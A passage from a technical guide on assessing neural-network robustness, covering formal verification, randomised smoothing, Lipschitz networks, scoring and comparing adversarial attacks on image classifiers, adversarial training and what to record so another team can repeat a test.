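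The standard for this work is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Under the standard, the tester defines both the network's possible behaviour and the requirement mathematically, then applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample (here, an adversarial example) or an inconclusive answer. The standard covers all types of neural network but describes formal methods as potentially hard to scale. The draft of Part 3 presents statistical methods as a complement because they can explore a wider range of conditions.

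### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to get a lower limit is to replace every number in the network with a range. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The hidden units use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

lead = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The lead is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. For the input (0.6, 0.4), it is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The table gives the ranges when an attacker can change each input by up to ε:

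| Quantity | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.00 to 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| h₂ | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| Lower limit on the lead | 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.3 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.3 = −0.10 |
| Result | Proved | Inconclusive |

The network is in fact robust at 0.15, where the smallest lead is 0.20. The interval method can't prove this because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.75, so the two can't occur together. For this input, interval bounds prove robustness only up to ε = 0.125, although the nearest error is at 0.25. In a deep network, the overestimates grow from layer to layer.

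### Why exact checking becomes expensive

A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem. If it splits the range of x₁ at 0.60 and bounds each half separately, the lower limit on the lead is 0.05 in both, which proves robustness at 0.15. It can also split on whether a hidden unit is active. When x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so x₁ cancels and the lead is 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.20. When x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the lead is at least 0.40.

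Each hidden unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so with 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers avoid most of these by using tighter bounds than intervals and splitting only the cases they can't yet settle, which is called branch and bound. But exact verification is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so a method that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist. For example, one set of test problems encodes logic puzzles as networks with a single hidden layer, so that verifying a network means deciding whether its puzzle has a solution.

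### The 2026 verification competition

Those puzzles come from an annual contest for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that ran PGD and then calculated bounds without splitting found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so most of the extra work in a modern verifier goes into proofs.

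| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision Transformers, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The percentages are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and Transformer sets removed images that were easy to verify. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, since some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, while the Transformers are tiny but contain operations that are hard to bound. The original verification of the collision-warning networks took from seconds to days and left some problems unfinished. Three tools now settle all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

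Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 Transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This may be an advance, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the Transformer set contains few images with known errors that could reveal a false proof.

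Rounding is another risk, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. Attacks can help check for both problems, since any success on a certified image reveals a mistake. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) ran PGD and Auto-PGD on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Auto-PGD changed the label of 3,342 images, so a certificate for any of them would have been false.

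### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without examining the network's layers, so it works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise when nothing else is known about the network. The method has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
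2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, the base classifier.
3. Return the label with the most votes. This vote is the model that users receive, known as the smoothed classifier.
4. From a fresh set of noisy copies, calculate a lower confidence limit, p, on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy that label.
5. If p is above one half, certify the L2 radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

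With two labels, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No change with an L2 length below 0.58 can alter the majority label.

The formula has the same form as the half-space formula for the distance to the nearest error, because a half-space is the worst case here. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance d. Of all the base classifiers that give the majority label to 99% of the original's noisy copies, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its majority share falls to

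Φ(2.33 − d/0.25)

The worst-case base classifier still gives the original label 94% of the votes after a shift of 0.2, 77% after 0.4 and 50% at 0.58. Any other base classifier gives it at least as many. With more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues assume that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so the radius is the same.

### Why sampling noise gives a guarantee here

An ordinary noise test can miss errors very close to the clean image. These errors have little effect on the smoothed classifier because it takes a vote over noisy copies of an image instead of relying on the base classifier's answer at one point. When an image is altered slightly, its noisy copies are spread over almost the same region as those of the original, so a small pocket of errors changes only a few votes. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and a company loses it by using the base classifier alone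 to save time.

The confidence limit matters because the tester sees only a sample. Suppose 99% of the copies get the majority label. At 99.9% confidence, the standard in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the certified radius for σ = 0.25 depends on the number of copies:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the majority share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.1% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
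| 100,000 | 98.9% | 0.57 |

There remains a chance of up to one in 1,000, for each image, that the procedure certifies too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 0.95. Certifying more requires heavier noise, which hides more of the picture. These are Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet:

| L2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
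| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 setup. An ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can also push an image towards a tied vote to force a refusal. The team behind a handgun filter would therefore need to decide what to do with a photograph when the filter gives no answer.

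Most networks do badly on noisy images unless they trained on them. A newer approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the network together count as the base classifier. The diffusion purifiers that failed under stronger attacks combined a similar denoiser and classifier but had no certified radius. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that denoised images differ from clean ones in ways that hurt the classifier. They improved certified accuracy by training the classifier on the most harmful denoising errors they could find.

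### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Another approach is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. Suppose its score changes by at most K times the L2 distance the image moves, where K is called a Lipschitz constant. If the score is 0.8 above the threshold, no change shorter than 0.8/K can alter the label. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of about a million, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Each layer therefore needs a constant of 1.

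In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this with networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, they raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points over earlier networks of this type. The guarantee involves no sampling, so it has no failure probability and doesn't require running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an input. However, it does require a specially designed network.

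### Certified accuracy next to attack results

Melis and colleagues trained networks to be easy to verify, then tested them with both AutoAttack and α,β-CROWN. Adversarial training uses a loss that may be lower than the true worst case, while interval bounds give one that can't be lower. Their training combines the bounds with adversarial examples and the predictions of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The budgets are all L-infinity:

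| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy on the test images must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no future attack within that budget can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.85 points. This narrow range is also unusually good evidence that AutoAttack missed very little on this network.

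The teacher is more accurate on clean images and probably more robust too, but nobody can prove its robustness. Its certified figure of about zero is a rough estimate, because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images. They verified none within 1,000 seconds each, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. A developer who wants the proof loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy, or 9.5 points at a budget of 2/255.

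A verifier can also run out of time before it reaches an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe a wide CIFAR-10 network with 85.37% clean accuracy and 60.28% certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on another 14.33% of the images, so without further attacks to narrow the range, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that no attack can change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, so its correct answers are certified at every radius. This is another reason certified accuracy needs to appear beside clean accuracy.

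### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one norm and one budget. An L2 radius of 0.58 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of up to about 2.7 brightness levels, well short of the usual budget of eight. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the same radius doesn't cover a change of one level to every value. The radius is also too small to be useful against patches, since a 50 by 50 pixel patch that changes each value by half the brightness range has an L2 length of about 43.

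A certificate for a test image also doesn't show how the model will handle photographs from a different setting. To prove something about a shift, the tester has to describe the shift mathematically. One problem set in the 2026 competition attaches a digit classifier to a generator that slants the digits, and several tools settled all 72 problems. But the proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. In another set, the camera moves, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

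For text, the gap between the proof and the real system is wider. The competition's sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and receive 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from each sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Each proof covers a box drawn around the numbers for some rewordings of a sentence. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any sentence a person could write.

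## Scoring the test and deciding what follows

An adversarial test usually includes several attacks, and the tester has to combine their results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. One attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 950, another makes it misclassify 280, and 200 images are in both groups.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 50 |
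| Only the first attack succeeds | 100 |
| Only the second attack succeeds | 80 |
| Both attacks succeed | 200 |
| Still correct after both attacks | 570 |

Robust accuracy is 57%. This is lower than the accuracy under the first attack alone (65%) or the second alone (67%), because an attacker who can run both needs only one of them to work on a given image.

The two totals are not enough to work this out. With 300 and 280 successes, robust accuracy could be as low as 37%, if the groups had no images in common, or as high as 65%, if the second attack worked only where the first did. The tester therefore has to save the result of every attack on every image. Carlini and colleagues recommend the score

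mean over images of (minimum over attacks of correct)

where "correct" is 1 if the model is right about the attacked image and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging over the images first and then taking the minimum gives 65% here, which is too high.

An attack success rate also needs a stated denominator. The 380 successes are 40% of the images the model originally got right, but the model ends up wrong on 43% of all images.

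AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the model still gets right. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows a sample run on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model got 46 right. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of those, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss broke one of the remaining 27, for a robust accuracy of 52%. Running the attacks in sequence saves time and gives the right total, but the second attack isn't necessarily weak just because it broke only one image, since AutoAttack didn't try it on the 19 that the first attack had already broken.

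### The sampling interval

With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 57%, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about three points, which gives a range of 54% to 60%. With 50 images the margin is about 14 points. The 52% in the sample run is therefore consistent with the 59.5% that the same model scores on the full test.

The margin covers only the chance variation in which images the tester drew. It doesn't account for errors that the attacks missed, so the true figure could be below 54%. It also doesn't cover photographs from other sources or differences between training runs of the same design.

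When two models are tested on the same images, comparing their results image by image can be more precise than comparing their scores using separate margins of error. If, out of 1,000 images, model A withstands the attacks on 30 where B fails, and B withstands them on 10 where A fails, then A leads by two percentage points, with a margin of error of only about 1.2 points.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. It starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. A minimum-distance attack provides the whole curve in one run.

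Curves can cross, as in this made-up example:

| L-infinity budget, in brightness levels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | 50% | 48% |
| 16 | 10% | 30% |

A test at eight levels would favour A by two points and give no hint that B is far better at 16.

Curves also help compare attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the same limit on forward and backward passes. Its software counts the passes, stops an attack at the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found, whereas many attack programs return only the last one. Very few attacks beat all the others. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the researchers found five programming errors.

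### How close an attack comes to the best known result

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this approach from single attacks to combinations. For each image, they take the smallest change that any attack in a pool found. The curve for these changes, called the attack frontier, gives the lowest estimate of robustness that the pool can provide, though a better attack outside the pool could lower it further.

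The attack optimality index measures how close one attack, or a combination, comes to the frontier:

(box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the frontier)

The area of the box is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at ten brightness levels, that area is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the area under the frontier is 4 and the area under the attack's curve is 4.5, the index is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 4) = 4.5/5, or 90%. An attack that finds no adversarial examples scores zero because the area under its curve equals the area of the box.

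Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to decide how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack gives the largest increase in the average index per pass. They then tested the combinations on 13 held-out defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The average index was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the original 17 models, so the combinations also worked on models that weren't used to build them.

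The next table compares the new combinations, at 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack, and counts ties in favour of the new combinations. The usual perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 under L1, 0.5 under L2 and 8/255 under L-infinity. For ImageNet, they are 40, 3 and 4/255 respectively.

| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget | Average advantage at the usual budget |
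|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The new combination improves on AutoAttack most clearly under L2, where it lowered one ImageNet model's robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under L-infinity at the usual budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger. Of the five results counted in the new combination's favour, four are ties.

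The "10 of 13" result for whole curves under L-infinity is also less decisive than it sounds. AutoAttack gives one point of the curve per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. The average indices were 99.6% for the new combination and 99.2% for AutoAttack, and the gap is small enough that the straight lines could explain part of it.

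AutoAttack is the better choice for a pass-or-fail decision at one L-infinity budget. It tests only that budget and stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so under L-infinity it averaged between about 200 and 6,700 passes per image on the held-out models. The new combination takes 12,000 passes per image, but one run covers all budgets. The new combinations are usually better for a full curve or for a test under L1 or L2.

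### How rankings change with the budget and the norm

Scionis and colleagues also define a defence frontier to rank models without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the model that was hardest to fool and use the distance from the image to that model's nearest known error. A model's defence optimality index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Testing at a single budget can rank two models differently from testing over a range of budgets. In one pair of CIFAR-10 models, the first had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, and the second had 58.9%. The second was more robust at larger budgets, and its index over the whole curve of accuracy against budget was slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

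The researchers also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and under L-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some movement is unavoidable because ranking models at a tiny budget is almost the same as ranking them by clean accuracy. Under L-infinity, the researchers found only one pair of models that changed order solely at budgets above the usual one, so most of the movement there probably comes from smaller budgets.

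Changing the norm mattered more. These are the ranks of three models among the 20 for CIFAR-10, by defence optimality index:

| Norm used in training | Under L-infinity | Under L2 | Under L1 | Under L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| L1 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| L0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The first model kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget but 7.8% at the usual L1 budget. Reporting only the L-infinity figure would badly mislead readers who face an attacker able to make large changes to a few pixels.

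Unlike a score at a single ε, the index averages over a range of budgets, some of which may not matter. A team whose threat model limits the attacker to four brightness levels should compare the curves only up to four levels.

Curves can also save time when a team chooses between models. Suppose a team has tested its current model with 12,000 passes per image and tests a new candidate with 4,000. More passes can only lower the candidate's curve. If that curve is already below the current model's at every budget, the team can reject the candidate without running the other 8,000 passes. This doesn't prove the current model is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower its curve too.

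Scionis and colleagues give three limits to their method. Both frontiers depend on which attacks and models are in the pool. Building the combinations requires running every attack on the reference models first, and the 12,000 passes don't include those runs. Every attack in the pool is a white-box gradient attack, so the method can't fairly test a defence that masks its gradients.

### What score is attainable

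RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Its maintainers accept only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because AutoAttack is less reliable on other models. The table gives the leading robust accuracies alongside clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity result is from the leaderboard, the CIFAR-100 result is from RobustBench's page for that dataset, and the other two are from the model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software.

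| Test | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |

A robust accuracy of 57% would rank around the middle of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard and eighth on the ImageNet one. On CIFAR-100 it would beat the record by 14 points, so the tester should first suspect that the attack was faulty. Ordinary models score 0% on the L-infinity tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though the one listed for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.8%.

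The leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. A model called MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, at 75.3%, but an attack using BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.1%, which put it in second place. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers added adversarial examples prepared on a related network.

These records may understate what is possible now because the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The CIFAR-10 leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, which many teams lack the resources to do.

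Bunzel's main concern is the loss of clean accuracy, which papers on defences rarely measure against an ordinary model. Compared with published ordinary models of exactly the same design, robust models lost an average of 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 under L2, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These figures are approximate because the published accuracies came from different training recipes. Comparing against the best ordinary model of any design roughly doubles the loss on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but part of the increase comes from better designs and more training data rather than from robustness.

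### From a score to a decision

The first step is to compare the result with the threshold the team set before the test, as the draft ISO standard also requires. If the threshold is 55%, a score of 57% is above it, but the interval extends down to 54%. Testing about 2,400 images would reduce the margin to two points. Lowering the threshold after seeing the score would make it useless as a safeguard.

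If the model fails, the right response depends on how much harm the errors do and who can cause them. For example, the marketplace's handgun filter passes the test if attackers succeed on at most 5% of guns. Suppose sellers with 20 uploads per gun get a photograph past the filter for 35 of the 500 guns (7%), and a white-box attack succeeds on 90%. The sellers' attack is the urgent problem because any seller can cause those errors today. The white-box attack matters if someone steals or copies the model, so its success rate is a reason to protect the weights and not publish the filter.

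The severity of a failure can change how soon the team needs to fix it. The team may have time for a careful repair if a moderator normally removes such listings within minutes, but may not if buyers can complete a purchase immediately.

Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are very unlikely and their errors are cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. The opposite can also be true. For Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, adversarial training paid off only if attacks made up at least 27% of inputs, but that calculation treats all errors as equally costly. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the 14.7-point loss on clean images and the 40.4-point gain under attack give a break-even share of

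14.7 / (14.7 + 100 × 40.4) ≈ 0.4%

The quickest response is to restrict what the model does. The marketplace could require a moderator's approval for every listing in the categories where sellers tend to hide guns, and leave the other categories to the filter.

Safeguards around the model take a little longer. The marketplace could suspend sellers after five blocked photographs instead of 20. If every upload had the same independent chance of getting through, this would cut the attackers' success rate from 7% to 1.8%. But if the filter always misses the same 35 guns, the new limit wouldn't lower the rate at all. The team therefore has to repeat the security test with the safeguard in place and an attacker who knows about it. If the safeguard rejects suspicious images, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as the rejection rule becomes stricter.

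Retraining takes longest. It is the best option when the errors are serious and neither restrictions nor safeguards can keep attackers away from them.

### Adversarial training as a repair

The usual way to repair the model itself is adversarial training, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, describe as the most reliable and widely used defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

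minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [the maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The inner maximum is the same problem that a fixed-budget attack tries to solve. In practice, training goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run a short PGD attack on each image, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
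4. Go on to the next batch and attack again, because the old adversarial examples may not fool the new weights.

With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

Luo and colleagues describe two common variants. In TRADES, the robustness term penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean and altered images. MART gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies.

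Adversarial training changes weights throughout the network, so the earlier noise and shift results no longer describe the model. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the thickest fog. The ordinary model scored 74.4%, and three adversarially trained ones scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Severe loss of contrast causes a similar drop. The average over all the corruptions can still improve, so a team with harbour cameras that looked only at the average could unknowingly install a model that performs worse in fog.

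There is less evidence about how adversarial training affects accuracy under distribution shift, but one study gives a reason to check. Luo and colleagues studied a variant that also trains on images altered to make the model more confident in the right answer. This variant made the network focus more on the background than ordinary adversarial training did. Such a network could lose accuracy in a new location with the same objects but different backgrounds.

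The team also has to repeat the adversarial test, using both the attack from training and a different kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack it was trained on, for example by masking its gradients. The new test should also include at least one other norm, because the model that ranked first under L-infinity did badly under L1. If the repaired model now fails the noise or shift test, the team has to choose between the two models or go back to restrictions and safeguards.

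### What another team needs to repeat the test

Incomplete reports make defences slow to re-test. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-tested nine defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to release their code and the exact weights they tested, with an installation guide and a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. A company that can't publish its weights could give a second team private access.

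Small details can change the result. Croce and colleagues discovered in 2022 that their software had been resizing and cropping corrupted ImageNet pictures that were already the right size. Removing that step changed the order of the top two models on the corruption leaderboard. Cinà and colleagues found differences between implementations, so "PGD, 100 steps" does not fully describe an attack.

| Item | What to record |
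|---|---|
| Model | the exact weights, design, numerical precision and any extra training data |
| Preprocessing | every step in order, and the point at which the budget applies |
| Threat model | goal, knowledge, permitted changes, norm, ε and number of tries |
| Test images | a list of the images and their labels, with the reason for any exclusions |
| Attacks | software and version, loss, steps, step size, restarts, target labels and random seeds |
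| Adaptive work | what the tester changed for this defence, what didn't work and how long it took |
| Checks on the attack | results with more steps, larger budgets, random changes and black-box attacks |
| Results for each image | the clean prediction, the outcome of every attack and the smallest successful change |
| Overall results | clean accuracy, robust accuracy with its interval, and the robustness curve |
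| Decision | the threshold, the date the team set it, and the response to the result |

The tester should also save the altered images, without rounding them in a way that undoes the attack. Another team can then confirm each reported error with one forward pass and check that the change is within the budget. For images on which every attack failed, there is no error to confirm, so the second team will have to run its own attacks.
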